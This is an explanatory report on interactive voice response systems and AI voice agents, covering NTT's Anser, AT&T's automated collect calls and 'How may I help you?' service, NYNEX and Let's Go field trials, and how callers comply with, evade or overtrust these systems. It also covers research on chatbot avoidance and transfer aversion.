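# What automated phone systems show about people evading and overtrusting conversational AI

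## How automated phone systems work and what their records can show

An interactive voice response (IVR) system plays prompts to a phone caller and acts on the caller's key presses or speech. Banks, airlines, phone companies and public agencies use them to give out information, carry out simple transactions and sort calls before a person picks up. The company or agency that runs the system is its operator, and the people who take calls there are agents. (Phone companies long called their own agents "operators", and callers said "operator" to reach one.) In the newest kind of system, called an AI voice agent, a language model conducts the conversation without a fixed menu.

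### One call from greeting to end

In 1981 the Japanese phone company NTT opened Anser, a service that let bank customers ask for their balance by voice. *Applications of Voice-Processing Technology in Telecommunications* (Wilpon, 1994) includes a sample call. The system greets the caller with the name of the service and prompts for a service number. The caller says "one, one", and software compares the sound with Anser's vocabulary of ten digits and six control words. The next prompt begins "You are asking for your account balance", so the caller can catch a recognition error before going further. The system then prompts for the branch number, account number and secret number, and reads out the balance. The caller says "OK" to finish or "Once More" to hear it again.

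Speech recognition is the weak stage. Wilpon, who worked on speech at AT&T, gives Anser's accuracy as 96.5%. If that figure is per word and the errors are independent, the system recognises all the digits in a twelve-digit number only about 65% of the time. Systems therefore ask callers to confirm what they said, and play another prompt when a caller is silent or says something the software cannot match. This second prompt usually repeats the first. Suhm's *Design Techniques to Increase Robustness of Telephone Speech User Interfaces* describes a field trial of a different wording, which apologised and then offered short phrases to copy, such as "make a payment". About 16% of callers reached that second prompt, and about a fifth of those then got to the right place, so the retry helped roughly 3% of all callers.

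A call that is not completed ends in either a transfer to an agent or a hang-up. Hanging up before the task is finished, or before an agent answers, is called abandonment.

### Keys and single words

Callers answer a touch-tone menu by pressing keys instead of speaking. AT&T's Speech Response Service, launched in 1986 for banking and airline reservations, spoke to callers but took their answers from the telephone keypad, according to AT&T Archives (2013). Tedium (2016) traces the idea to bank tellers who checked customers' balances this way in the 1970s. Callers have to remember arbitrary pairings of numbers and actions, as Boyce of AT&T Labs complained in *Natural Spoken Dialogue Systems For Telephony Applications*, and the top menu has to use vague group names because it covers so many functions. AT&T's customer service line had as many as five menus and 25 choices by the time the company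 replaced it, as Coughlin (2002) reported in *AT&T's new help service allows customers to speak freely*.

Speech recognition was supposed to replace the keypad, but early systems worked only if callers said a listed word and nothing else. In AT&T's trials in the mid-1980s, about 20% of utterances contained something extra, from background noise to a full polite sentence. Wilpon thought it "grossly naive" to expect hundreds of millions of people to say only the listed words. In 1990, AT&T responded with word spotting, which picks a key word out of whatever surrounds it. From "I'd like to make a collect call please", the software picks out only "collect". Callers can talk more or less normally, but the system responds to only a handful of words.

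### AT&T's collect calls, 1992

The person who receives a collect call pays for it, so they have to agree to the charge first. On AT&T's long-distance network, a human agent asked for that agreement until 1992, when the company began giving the job to a word-spotting system. The Christian Science Monitor's *AT&T Operators Try to Pull Plug On Technology*, published that May, describes the steps. The caller dialled 0 and the number, and the computer asked what kind of call it was. If the caller said "collect", the computer asked for their name, rang the other party, replayed the name and waited for a "yes" or a "no". The system recognised five words from the caller: "operator" and four ways of billing a call.

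AT&T said a caller could say the fifth word, "operator", at any time and a human would come on the line, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Will Cut Up to a Third of Its Operators*. A human would also come on if the caller seemed to be having trouble. Gerald Hines, who ran the company's operator services, told The Christian Science Monitor that even a noise or phrase the computer didn't understand would bring a person. Boyce, writing some years later, reports that the prompt then in use listed the four call types, followed by "or operator now". Neither AT&T's promise nor the prompt shows how long callers then waited for an agent.

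AT&T expected the system to replace 3,000 to 6,000 of its 18,000 long-distance agents by 1994, and planned to close 21 of its 31 offices. The Communications Workers of America, the company's largest union, fought the plan. On Mother's Day, a Pittsburgh agent who was president of her union local told callers "Thank you for using AT&T and a live operator", a line from the union's campaign. The union pointed to agents who had talked parents of choking babies through first aid while contacting emergency services. Hines replied that people in a crisis dial 911 or the local operator, and that dialling 00 would still reach a person at AT&T. Morton Bahr, the union's president, said people don't like talking to a machine when they need help. AT&T answered that only 5% of callers still used an agent to place a call, as USA Today's *Decisionline* (1992) reported, and that four in five people who had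 tried the system rated it good or excellent.

Both sides spoke for callers while having something of their own at stake. The Los Angeles Times also asked a telecommunications consultant, Lauren Weinstein, who expected confusion once the system left its test cities. If the person at the other end said "I don't know," the system might detect the "no" and hang up. The Monitor found a smaller sign of trouble. A Pennsylvania firm that sold crossword answers through speech recognition had recently added live staff to the automated line at its own headquarters.

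The system spread anyway. Wilpon expected it to handle more than a billion calls a year by the end of 1993, and Coughlin estimated the saving at up to $300 million a year. The union, the Communications Workers of America, later wrote in *Operators Still a Human Voice in Changing Telecom World* that voice recognition had "decimated operator ranks". Because the prompt offered "operator" to every caller, the call volumes are better evidence that callers would tolerate the system than they would be if callers had no alternative, but they don't show that callers preferred it.

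### From "How may I help you?" to AI voice agents

In August 2001 AT&T began a national rollout, in selected markets, of a service that opened with "How may I help you?" and let customers answer in their own words. This kind of service can identify a request even when it mishears many of the words. A caller who wants credit for a misdialled call will probably say both "wrong telephone number" and "I just made", and Boyce explains that either phrase points to that request. An experimental version classified 97% of requests correctly while misrecognising 32% of the words. AT&T told Coughlin that the live service understood about 80% of customers.

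Callers can phrase their requests however they like, but the system assigns each one to one of a fixed set of types, 15 in the early version. In *Semantic Information Processing of Spoken Language*, Gorin, Wright and colleagues extended the method to questions about bills and calling plans. They defined 19 types, but 26% of requests fitted none of them and needed an agent, and 12% of utterances involved more than one type. The data came from recordings of customers talking to human agents. The researchers expected people to speak more simply to a machine, so requests made to an automated system may be easier to classify.

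An AI voice agent works without a fixed list of request types. Virgin Media O2, a British phone and broadband company, announced one for routine broadband faults on 24 September 2026. Mobile News' *Virgin Media O2 puts AI voice bot on broadband support calls* notes that customers who need more help can still speak to a person. The agent takes a small share of the company's calls, according to EconoTimes' *Virgin Media O2 Begins Gradual AI Voice Agent Rollout for Broadband Calls*. Deutsche Telekom is going further by replacing its phone menus with AI agents, its AI chief told Dina (2026) in *'It's goosebumps'*.

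Most of these systems combine three programs, as *MTVA-Bench* (2026) describes. One turns speech into text, a language model decides what to say and which of the company's tools to use, such as a booking system, and another program speaks the reply. Errors can occur at any of these steps. In one of the benchmark's examples, the model correctly chooses the function for rescheduling a delivery, then passes it garbled input. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents on simulated calls, mainly distinguishes what an agent says from what it does. Saying "I've moved your delivery" is a separate step from changing the delivery database, and the caller hears only the statement.

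### Four words for what callers do

Suppose a caller has a strange charge on her phone bill. Compliance means answering in the form the system requests, whether or not the caller trusts it. She complies when she says "billing" in response to a prompt for one word. Evasion is anything a caller does to avoid or get past the system instead of using it, such as pressing 0 repeatedly when she reaches a second menu. Escalation is the transfer of the call from the system to a human agent, whether the caller requests it or the system initiates it. In her case, the system transfers her after she keeps pressing 0. Overtrust is relying on a system more than its reliability justifies. She overtrusts the system if, on her next call, it announces a refund and she never checks her bill, although one in five such announcements is wrong.

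One act can fall under several of these categories. A collect caller in 1992 who said "operator" caused an escalation. The caller was complying, since the prompt offered that word, and may well have been evading the machine too.

### What each kind of evidence misses

What is known about callers comes from call logs, field trials, surveys and incentivised experiments.

A call log records which prompts the system played, what the caller pressed or said, and where the call left the automated system. Many operators had much less than that. In *System and method for assessing a call center*, a patent filed in 2002, Peterson, Suhm and colleagues complained that standard reports counted visits to each menu without linking them to particular calls. The reports also listed any call that ended inside the automated system as "resolved", whether or not the caller had learned anything useful. The containment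 rate, the share of calls that are not transferred to a human agent, doesn't make that distinction either. A fuller log would at least show whether, for example, an account balance played before the caller hung up, but it wouldn't show why the caller hung up. The caller may have heard enough, lost patience or been interrupted.

Call records also can't show whether the system transferred a caller to the right department, because that becomes clear only when the caller explains the problem to the agent. Peterson and colleagues therefore recorded thousands of calls from beginning to end, and Speech Technology's *Lessons Learned from Deploying Natural Language Call Routing* recommends the same. Having someone listen to a few hundred calls and take notes was cheaper but somewhat less accurate.

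In a field trial, an operator tries a new system on live callers, ideally while others stay on the old one. Human Factors International describes a good design by Suhm and colleagues, who diverted a random subset of callers from a touch-tone menu to a system that asked them to state their business. Because the callers were chosen at random, any difference in outcomes was unlikely to come from a difference in callers. But a trial covers one company's customers for a limited time, and the companies running these trials often had a system to sell or staff costs to cut. Suhm worked for BBN, which supplied call-routing technology, and AT&T tested its own technology. Weinstein's objection in 1992 that "tests are limited situations" applies to most of these trials.

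Surveys record opinions that logs and trials leave out. AT&T's four-in-five figure came from people who had used the system in a test market, and a rating of "good" doesn't show whether they would have chosen it over an agent. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, asked 400 people to recall a recent dealing with either a chatbot or a live agent. Between 34% and 42% of the chatbot users said it had resolved their request, against roughly 79% to 87% of those who had dealt with an agent. The gap is large, but memory is selective and people may take different problems to a chatbot than to a person, so the survey cannot show how well each would have handled the same problem.

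The same researchers designed experiments to get round this. Participants chose between an agent, who always solved the problem after a wait, and a chatbot, which was available at once but might fail and send them to the queue. Each participant made 33 such choices and then sat through three of them, picked at random, in real time, so a careless choice could mean a longer wait. In the basic version, every stage lasts 20 seconds. The agent takes 40 seconds, 20 in line and 20 in service. If the chatbot succeeds with probability *p*, its expected time is 20 + (1 − *p*) × 40 seconds, which equals the agent's 40 when *p* is one half. Someone who only wanted to finish sooner on average would choose the chatbot whenever it succeeds more than half the time, so if people choose it less often than that, they must have another reason. To separate a dislike of machines from a dislike of being passed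 along, the researchers showed some participants the same two options without the words "chatbot" and "live agent".

Logs and surveys cannot isolate motives this way, but the setup was artificial. The stages averaged 20 or 40 seconds, participants clicked through screens instead of phoning, and none had a real problem to resolve, such as a broken router or a disputed bill. Kagan and colleagues found that participants avoided the chatbot slightly more when research assistants played the live agents over real chat than when the agent was only a label on the screen. Experiments that rely on labels may therefore understate how much callers mind dealing with a machine.

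## Whether callers answer a machine the way it asks

Callers can comply with a machine they doubt, and they can answer in a form it can't use even when they trust it completely. Call recordings are good evidence of compliance but poor evidence of trust, because they don't capture what callers expect the machine to do with their answers.

During AT&T's trials of "How may I help you?", before the 2001 launch, one caller wanted to know the amount of a bill. The software took this as a request to place a call and charge it to another number, so it asked for that number. The caller gave an 800 number, then keyed in the same number when the system asked where to call, and the system put the call through. *Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System* (Walker, Langkilde-Geary and colleagues, 2011) classes the call as a failure, although the caller had complied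 at every step. The caller may have assumed the system was handling the request correctly, or may have given up on it and hoped to reach a person, and we can't tell which from the transcript.

### NYNEX's trials on real callers

NYNEX, the phone company for New York and much of New England, measured whether callers who didn't know they were in an experiment answered automated prompts as instructed. *Collection and Analysis of Data from Real Users* (Spitz, 1991) reports that the company's researchers attached equipment to an agent's workstation, which received calls at random. The equipment played a prompt and recorded the answer. The researchers also recorded callers answering human agents for comparison.

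One trial used the intercept service, which catches calls to numbers that are out of service. The prompt asked callers what number they had dialled, and the target answer was only digits. About 14% of 2,223 answers to the machine contained something more, such as "I think the number is", compared with 41% of 1,571 answers to a human agent. Making the prompt slower or wordier made no difference. A greeting that explained the automated service made callers less likely to give only digits, with 19.2% of answers straying from plain digits, compared with 4.9% without the greeting. Spitz concluded that people recognise a machine at once and adjust their speech without being told.

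Another trial offered directory assistance callers a direct connection for an extra charge. When a human agent made the offer, only about 9% of the people who accepted said just "yes", while the rest said "yes, please", "sure" or something else. The share rose to 48% when callers heard a recording of the agent's question, 85% when a prompt asked for "yes" or "no", and 92% when a prompt told them to say "yes" or hang up. These percentages cover only callers who accepted aloud, so the last prompt may have produced cleaner answers partly because people who would have worded their acceptance differently dropped out.

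Directory assistance callers were less cooperative when a machine asked them for a city. Across almost 27,000 responses, the share who said only a city name ranged from 15% to 64%, depending on the wording of the prompt. Between 14% and 23% said nothing, which hardly ever happened with an agent. Many of these people called often and expected a familiar exchange, and Spitz suggests that the unexpected prompt threw them off. NYNEX had good reason to keep adjusting the wording. When it announced speech recognition for directory assistance, it expected to save about two seconds of an agent's time per call, or 1,500 hours of work a day across 2.7 million daily requests.

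Better wording mainly helps people who already understand the question. *User Interfaces for Voice Applications* describes how Bellcore, a research company serving the regional phone companies, studied people receiving collect calls. Replacing "Will you accept the call?" with an instruction to say yes or no raised the share of one-word answers from 54.5% to 80.8%. But about 10% gave replies such as "She's not here" under both wordings. Instructions also fail to change some speaking habits. Early recognisers needed a pause after each digit, and in one study 35% of the customers who spoke a seven-digit number ran the digits together despite being told not to.

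### When compliance was not enough

New England Telephone, part of NYNEX, put the intercept question into regular service in early 1990. Callers could key in the number they had dialled, and a speech recogniser took over if they didn't. Yashchin and Ortel (1991) analysed 1,636 recorded responses in *Experience with speech recognition in automating telephone operator functions*. Of these, 54% contained only digits, 14% contained extra speech and 32% contained no speech. Spitz gives no figure for silence in the intercept trial.

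Many callers who complied gained nothing by it. The recogniser got the whole number right in only 49% of the digits-only responses. To avoid acting on errors, the service accepted a result only if it had seven digits, a valid exchange code and a high confidence score, and it sent all other calls to an agent. Only 282 responses passed, though 881 were in the right form.

*The VOIS project in retrospect* (Ortel and Yashchin, 1993) reported about 9 million calls and an 85% fall in the traffic reaching agents after three years. The 85% doesn't measure how often callers spoke when asked, because more than half of the automated calls used the keypad and the phone company was also retiring the old exchanges that needed the service.

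Letting people speak didn't always persuade more of them to take part. Basson, Springer and colleagues (1996), in *User participation and compliance in speech automated telecommunications applications*, reviewed trials of four services: the call-connection offer, directory requests, phone banking and a customer call centre. A hidden person stood in for the speech recogniser (the "Wizard of Oz" method) to test callers' reactions before the technology was ready. Participation was 30% higher with speech than with touch-tone at the call centre, but speech had no advantage in banking. Fay (1994), in *User acceptance of automatic speech recognition in telephone services*, similarly found that people preferred touch-tone for registering for college courses but speech for disconnecting a phone.

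How many numbers callers had to enter may explain some of this. Suhm puts the accuracy of digit entry at 80–90% by keypad and 60–75% by voice, and found that callers kept using keys for digits after the novelty of speech wore off. Someone who ignores a request to speak may prefer the keypad.

### Open prompts

In its "How may I help you?" research, AT&T tried to make the machine adapt to the caller. Gorin, Riccardi and Wright (1999), in *How May I Help You?*, wanted a system that would act on what people say, "in contrast to what one would like them to say". They started with 10,000 requests to human agents, averaging 19 words each. Riccardi, Gorin and colleagues, in *A Spoken Language System for Automated Call Routing*, report that their recogniser got only about half the words right.

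The designers still wanted shorter requests, so they tested ways of showing callers that they had reached a machine. *Natural Spoken Dialogue Systems For Telephony Applications* describes a Wizard-of-Oz study of 545 callers and four greetings. Callers made shorter requests after a long explanation that the service was automated, and even shorter ones when the same explanation was in a synthetic voice. They were less satisfied with both versions. A brief sound effect before the ordinary greeting later proved about as effective as the long explanation and took much less time.

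AT&T's result seems to contradict NYNEX's finding that an explanation made answers worse. The most likely reason is that the callers started with different beliefs. A recorded request for digits already sounds like a machine, so NYNEX's callers learned nothing useful from the greeting. AT&T had modelled its prompts on how its own agents spoke, so a caller could reasonably mistake the voice for a person.

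Walker and colleagues report that the AT&T system completed 67% of 4,692 live calls. In the rest, the caller hung up, an agent monitoring the call took over, or the system carried out the wrong task.

Open prompts work better when callers already know what a service can do. Witt and Williams (2003), in *Two Studies of Open vs. Directed Dialog Strategies in Spoken Dialog Systems*, diverted live calls from an electronics company's support line. After a simple welcome, 47% of callers who heard a list of options said enough to route the call, compared with 31% of those who heard "What can I help you with?" A quarter of the open-prompt group, which had only 60 callers, reacted with obvious confusion, for example by saying "Hello?" On another company's line for its own employees, who knew roughly what the line was for, open and menu prompts did about equally well, at 67–73%.

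### Pittsburgh's bus line and its paid callers

Carnegie Mellon University's Let's Go system began giving out Pittsburgh bus times in March 2005, during the hours when nobody staffed the transit authority's phones. Callers therefore couldn't hold out for a human agent, which is one common reason for not answering the way a system asks.

Raux, Bohus and colleagues (2006), in *Doing Research on a Deployed Spoken Dialogue System*, tested three opening prompts on about 1,000 calls each. The system could not interpret 32% of first answers when it asked for a bus number or departure place, and 53% when it asked "What can I do for you?" An intermediate wording, "What bus information are you looking for?", had a failure rate of 29%, close to that of the narrow question, because many callers took it as a request for a route number. The three versions completed similar shares of calls, probably because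 the system went back to the narrow question after two failures.

Researchers also used the same system to compare real callers with the people who usually take part in experiments. In *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007) paid 39 university students to call from a quiet lab and look for three bus trips each, then compared these calls with 200 from the public. The system gathered enough information to look up an answer in 80.7% of the students' calls but only 67% of the public's, even though one of the students' trips involved a transfer that the system couldn't handle explicitly. Only background noise was recorded in 2% of the students' opening turns, compared with 20% of the public's. Real callers also interrupted more and asked for help more often.

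The students had two minutes to practise, and the researchers paid them for their time, with no bonus for finishing. They also had no bus to catch, while a member of the public might be calling as the bus approached. The students' calls were longer, and Ai and colleagues suggest that the students were more patient and tried harder.

Volunteers differ from real callers even in how they pause. NYNEX trained a recogniser on city names that volunteers had read over the phone. It recognised 95.9% of other volunteers' recordings but only 52% of real callers'. Most of the gap came from the silence before the name, which varied more in length among real callers. Volunteers knew they had limited time before the next prompt, and the researchers had trimmed their recordings. Replacing only the recogniser's model of silence raised its accuracy on real callers to 82%.

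A lab test can favour a system that does worse with real callers. In *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, Black, Burger and colleagues had speech researchers try several systems for the Pittsburgh bus task, then put three of them on the public line. The system that did best with the researchers completed 89.4% of their calls correctly, but only 64.6% of the public's. Another system, which asked for one item at a time, fell only from 74.6% to 71.9% and came out ahead. The researchers probably needed less guidance about what to say than the public did.

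Some of this gap is due to noise and poor recognition, not unwilling callers. *Let's Go Public!*, by Raux, Langner and Bohus, reports that the recogniser got 68% of words wrong in Let's Go's first weeks, compared with 17% for native speakers in earlier controlled tests. Lab results overstate both how much callers cooperate and how accurately the system recognises their answers.

### Silence, long stories and unknown words

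Silence is the hardest response to interpret. In Witt and Williams's two studies, between 14% and 45% of first responses were silent, depending on the prompt, while no more than 3% were explicit requests for an agent. A good deal of silence looks like uncertainty about what to say, since better prompts helped, and they shouldn't help much if silence were mostly refusal. In Witt and Williams's employee study, callers who failed at an open question did better when a more specific prompt followed, though callers who failed at a menu did worse when they heard another one. In Suhm's trial, 80% of the people who reached the second prompt, which included sample answers, said something.

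The callers who stay silent a second time are harder to explain. Some may have put the phone down or be talking to someone else, and others may be waiting for a person. On the New England line, callers who said nothing usable went to an agent, so staying silent got them to a person whether or not they meant it as a tactic.

Someone who tells a long story to a word-spotting system is usually trying to cooperate. If a caller explains that a call won't go through and politely asks the machine to try it, the explanation either contains none of the words the system can spot or includes one by accident, which sends the call the wrong way. This caller has misjudged the machine, and may have trusted it more than someone who just says "collect". Suhm's sample answers reduced the average response from 7.7 words to 2.9, which suggests that many people will be brief once they hear an example.

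There is even less reason to suspect refusal when a caller uses a synonym. Hone and Baber (2001) call the match between the words people use and the words a system accepts "habitability". A caller who says "sure" to a system that accepts only "yes" has understood the question and agreed to the offer. In NYNEX's trial, "sure" made up 10% of acceptances when the machine copied the agent's question, and none when it asked for "yes" or "no".

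Callers' attempts to repair a misunderstanding can look like bad behaviour too. When Let's Go failed to understand them, callers repeated themselves, rephrased or changed their request about equally often. The system made more errors when they spoke loudly, over-pronounced their words or sounded frustrated, although speaking this way may have been as much a result of the errors as a cause. Let's Go's apology made matters worse, because callers tended to start talking right after "Sorry, I didn't catch that" and missed the examples that followed. The designers removed the apology.

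Misunderstanding can also turn into refusal within a single call. *User Interfaces for Voice Applications* gives the transcript of an employee reading an authorisation code to an early system that needed a pause after every digit. She ran the digits together, and the system told her only to repeat them. She repeated them more loudly, and when it asked again, she said, "how many times do you want me to repeat it?" and hung up.

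### What better speech recognition has changed

Modern recognisers accept continuous speech, and a language model can work out that "sure" means yes or find the request in a rambling story. Callers to an AI voice agent no longer have to pause between digits or guess which words are on a list. The failure rates from the 1990s and 2000s are therefore weak evidence of how often today's systems misunderstand a clear request.

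Many automated phone systems still tell callers how to speak. Call Centre Helper's *Customer Service Greetings* quotes Apple's system telling callers that it can handle complete sentences, and HelloFresh's asking for "one or two words". A caller who has just used one system may well answer the other in the wrong form.

Better speech recognition doesn't prevent turn-taking errors, either. Raux and colleagues listened to 102 Let's Go calls and found turn-taking failures in 85% of them. The most common failure was that the system stopped talking because it mistook a noise or a murmur of agreement for an interruption. Today's voice agents should make fewer such mistakes, but they still have to judge whether a caller who pauses has finished speaking or is looking for an account number.

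It also can't help with callers who leave before speaking. About 10% of Let's Go calls ended without the caller taking a turn. In *How to reduce voice AI abandonment with one simple technique*, DigitalGenius, which sells voice AI agents, describes callers hanging up during an agent's opening message and attributes this to impatience with automation or with being talked at. It recommends a shorter opening, which might keep impatient callers on the line but would do less for people who object to talking to a machine at all.

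## How and why callers get round the machine

Evasion is anything callers do to avoid the machine, whatever their reasons. Someone who presses 0 before the menu finishes may be in a hurry, have a problem that no menu covers, or object to machines on principle, and the call log records the same key press in each case.

### Zero, "agent" and silence

The best count of callers pressing 0 comes from Suhm and colleagues' field trial. According to Human Factors International, 24.9% of the 95,904 callers who stayed on the touch-tone menu pressed 0 immediately. Dialling 0 had long connected callers to the phone company's staff, and people tried it even on menus that didn't offer it, as The Christian Science Monitor noted in 2003.

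Survey figures are higher because they count anyone who has ever tried to get past a menu. In 2019 Clutch, a directory of business services, surveyed 501 Americans who had recently called businesses. Panko's *How Businesses Should Set Up Their IVR Menu* reports that 70% had pressed 0 to get past a menu and 65% had said a word such as "operator" or "agent".

Callers often have to ask for a person more than once. In The Seattle Times' *Navigating the automated-phone-system maze* (2006), reporters had to press 0 eighteen times to reach a person at AOL. At Macy's they had to press 3 and then say "customer service" five or six times.

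Callers could get past a touch-tone system by staying silent because rotary-dial phones can't send tones. The system had to connect silent callers to someone or lose everyone with a rotary phone. The Seattle Times' *How to outsmart automated phone systems* (2005) advised readers to pretend they had one. Rotary phones have nearly vanished, but 100.3 The Peak's *How To Get To A Real Human On A Customer Service Call* (2025) still recommends silence, because many systems time out and connect the caller to a person. Many silent callers are just confused, so a count of silences would overstate how many people use the trick.

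Callers can also give the menu a false answer. The 2006 guide suggested choosing a department that deals with money, such as sales or cancellations, because staff there seemed to answer quickly and could transfer the call. It also suggested the Spanish option, which sometimes led to a bilingual agent sooner. The Conversation's *Customer service on hold* reports that one woman told researchers she pretended not to speak English.

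These are anecdotes, and the behaviour would be hard to spot in call logs, because someone who picks "sales" to dispute a bill looks like a caller who wants to buy something. The trick can also delay the caller. Suhm, writing in Speech Technology, estimates that a misrouted call wastes one to three minutes, because the caller has to wait again and explain the problem to a second agent.

### Shortcut lists and phones that wait

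Paul English, a co-founder of the travel site Kayak, started collecting shortcuts around 2003. His phone company had transferred him to four departments, which gave contradictory answers to a simple question about call forwarding. His "IVR Cheat Sheet" listed companies, their phone numbers and the steps to reach a person. Udell (2016), in *customer service and human dignity*, recalls the American Express entry as "0 repeatedly" and the entry for one Bank of America line as a single star. Company insiders secretly supplied some of the back-door numbers.

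The list quickly became popular. CBS News reported that more than a million people had downloaded it, though English spoke of a million "hits", which could mean far fewer people. By November 2006 his website, GetHuman, covered 500 companies and agencies and drew about 10,000 visitors a day.

The shortcuts got people through, but how fast depended on the company. Staff at NPR (2005) tried 15 of them and reached a person in 56 seconds on average. That same month, The Seattle Times tested about 60 lines and spent more than two and a half hours on hold, or roughly two and a half minutes per line. United Airlines took 16½ minutes even with the shortcut, because a shortcut skips the menu but not the queue. Neither test timed the same calls through the menu, so we can't tell how much time the shortcuts saved.

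Some newer tools wait on hold for the caller. Google introduced Hold for Me on its Pixel phones in 2020, and Apple added Hold Assist to the iPhone in 2025. Both listen to the hold music and alert the owner when a person comes on the line. Google's search engine will also phone some local businesses to ask about prices or availability, so the user doesn't have to be on the call. Callers had already improvised something similar, and many of those interviewed for *Customer service on hold* said they opened a live chat with the company while they were stuck in its phone system.

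### How operators responded

English hoped that companies would simplify their phone systems once they saw how much effort people put into avoiding them. Some systems did become easier to use. Comcast began offering to call customers back when an agent was free, and more companies told callers how long they would wait.

Other companies made it harder to reach a person. In its 2005 test, The Seattle Times found that some systems hung up when callers pressed 0, while others responded as if they had not understood. The copy of the cheat sheet printed in Institutional Investor's *beating the phone system* also warned that some systems would hang up. Macy's promised that autumn to tell callers in the first menu how to reach a person. A year later, the newspaper found that the menu was more confusing and that the system asked for a Social Security number before transferring the call. Macy's was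 one of ten companies whose systems had become worse for callers.

Companies don't always disable the 0 key deliberately. In November 2006, Consumerist's *WaMu Disables Zero To Operator* (2006) reported that the phone system at Washington Mutual, a bank, had stopped accepting 0 and was hanging up on callers who kept pressing it. An agent called it an error, and the key was working again within the hour. It may well have been a fault, since a bank that had decided to block the key probably wouldn't have restored it so quickly.

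Operators have a reason to disable zero besides wearing callers down, because callers who press it all reach the same desk, where the staff can't answer many of their questions. AOL argued that people who skipped its menus might wait longer and be transferred several times before reaching the right person. That's plausible, but it doesn't explain why the system took eighteen presses to recognise that a caller wanted to skip them. Two call-centre consultants who spoke to The Seattle Times in 2005 told their clients to keep the zero option.

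Speech Technology's *The Voice Option in Customer Service Must Not Be the Only One* complained that by late 2016 AT&T's customer line accepted only speech. Callers could no longer use the keypad, even to press 0.

A subtler method is to make callers go through more menus before they reach an agent. Rob McDougall, who runs a company that sells call-centre software, told CX Dive that pressing 0 and saying "agent" both failed on an airline's line, and he went through five or six submenus before reaching a person. He calls these "speed bumps" and says they keep about 15% of calls away from agents. He doesn't say how many of those callers solved their problem some other way and how many gave up.

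AARP, the American organisation for older people, still recommends pressing zero to reach a person, and passes on a tip from a TikTok video to enter 0 and the pound sign three times in a row.

### When the machine saves time

The simplest explanation for evasion is that callers want to save time. Suppose the queue for an agent lasts *W* minutes, and the machine takes *t* minutes and solves the problem with probability *p*. If it fails, the caller joins the queue anyway. Trying the machine first then takes *t* + (1 − *p*)*W* minutes on average, against *W* for going straight to the queue, so the machine saves time only when

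*t* < *pW*.

If the queue takes ten minutes and the machine succeeds 40% of the time, trying the machine first saves time on average only if it takes less than 4 minutes. A three-minute machine lowers the average to 9 minutes, and a five-minute machine raises it to 11. A caller who also counts the *s* minutes spent talking to the agent can replace the queue time *W* with *W* + *s*, which raises the limit somewhat.

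In the survey by Kagan and colleagues, chatbots resolved 34–42% of requests, and 54–70% of chatbot users said their conversation had lasted at least three minutes. At a 40% success rate, a three-minute chatbot conversation saves time on average only if the queue for an agent is longer than seven and a half minutes. Most of those who had dealt with an agent had waited less than three. Even if a successful chatbot conversation spares the customer a five-minute talk with an agent as well as a two-minute wait, it must take less than 2.8 minutes to save time on average. On these rough figures, many people who avoid the chatbot are right to, if they care only about speed. The answers date from June 2022 and July 2023, so today's systems may well do better.

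An average success rate can also be a poor guide for an individual caller. A machine that solves 40% of all requests might solve nearly every balance enquiry and almost no billing disputes. Someone with a billing dispute would then do better to press 0 at once. The menu may have no option that fits the problem. Suhm's example is a customer who can no longer afford a service and wants to disconnect it, but has to choose between "moving" and "other". In Clutch's survey, 69% of people listed listening to irrelevant options among their top three frustrations with phone menus, and 67% included being unable to describe their problem fully.

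The rule also explains why evasion is more attractive when a phone can wait on hold for the caller. If ten minutes on hold then bothers the caller only as much as five did before, the limit falls from 4 minutes to 2. Inaccurate wait estimates also affect the choice. The Seattle Times found in 2005 that systems often exaggerated the wait, which would push callers towards the machine even when the queue was faster.

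### Reluctance to risk a transfer

Kagan and colleagues tested whether average time alone explains how people choose between a live agent and a chatbot that might fail. In the first of three experiments, they analysed the choices of 597 people. Each person made three sets of 11 choices, and in each set one feature of the chatbot gradually improved: its success rate (from 25% to 75%), its speed, or the wait after a failure. On average, the chatbot was slower than the live agent in the first five choices, equally fast in the sixth and faster in the last five. Someone who cared only about average time would choose the chatbot about 5.5 times out of 11.

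People chose the chatbot more often as it improved, so time mattered to them. But even when it was faster on average, the share choosing it was 10 to 70 percentage points lower than it would have been if people had cared only about saving time.

To find out why, the researchers removed the possible causes one at a time. The simplest version removed the words "chatbot" and "live agent" and the element of chance. Participants chose between waiting and then being served, and a route that always split the service into two stages with a wait between them. Although they knew exactly how long everything would take, they still picked the split route only 4.47 times out of 11 on average when the stages were short, and 4.32 times when the stages were twice as long. The researchers call this preference for getting everything done in one go transfer aversion.

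When the researchers restored the chance of failure, still without the labels, people chose the two-stage route even less often. This is risk aversion applied to time. Someone might prefer a certain 40 seconds to an even chance of 20 or 60, although the average is the same. The researchers call the two effects together gatekeeper aversion, meaning reluctance to enter a service whose first stage may fail and pass the customer on. A receptionist who can answer some questions but must refer the rest to a specialist is also a gatekeeper.

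In a model fitted to the choices, time spent waiting and being served after the chatbot had failed counted about 23% more heavily than the same time spent with the agent from the start. If that held for the ten-minute queue above, the limit would drop from 4 minutes to about 2.6, so people would still avoid a machine that took three minutes, even though it saved them a minute on average. The experiment's waits were short, though, and nobody knows whether the same weight applies to ten minutes on hold.

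### Whether callers dislike machines as such

The third explanation is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a service because a machine provides it, even when the process and performance are the same. The surveys seem to support this. Clutch found that 88% of people preferred a live agent to a phone menu. *Consumers Dissatisfied With Interactive Voice Response* (Eddy, 2016) reports on the same survey of 1,321 Americans as *Customer service on hold*. Of those surveyed, 90% wanted a live agent from the start, and half felt that phone menus show "machines are taking over". Interactions, an industry group, paid for the survey.

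But these questions had people compare a menu that often fails with a person who usually doesn't, and their reasons suggest that this difference in performance matters more to them than human company. In the second wave of Kagan and colleagues' survey, 54% said they preferred live agents because agents can handle more complicated requests. Only 16% said it was because they like interacting with a human, slightly more than the 12% who preferred chatbots because they don't. Respondents to the Interactions survey trusted a person to "see it through", which is also about getting a result.

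Kagan and colleagues tested for algorithm aversion directly in two small studies before their main experiment. In the first, 113 people tried a 20-second interaction with a chatbot and another with a live agent, then picked one for a longer session, and 56 chose the agent. In the second, 100 people chose between two-stage services that differed only in whether a chatbot or a live agent handled the first stage, and 49 chose the agent. With everything else equal, people showed no preference.

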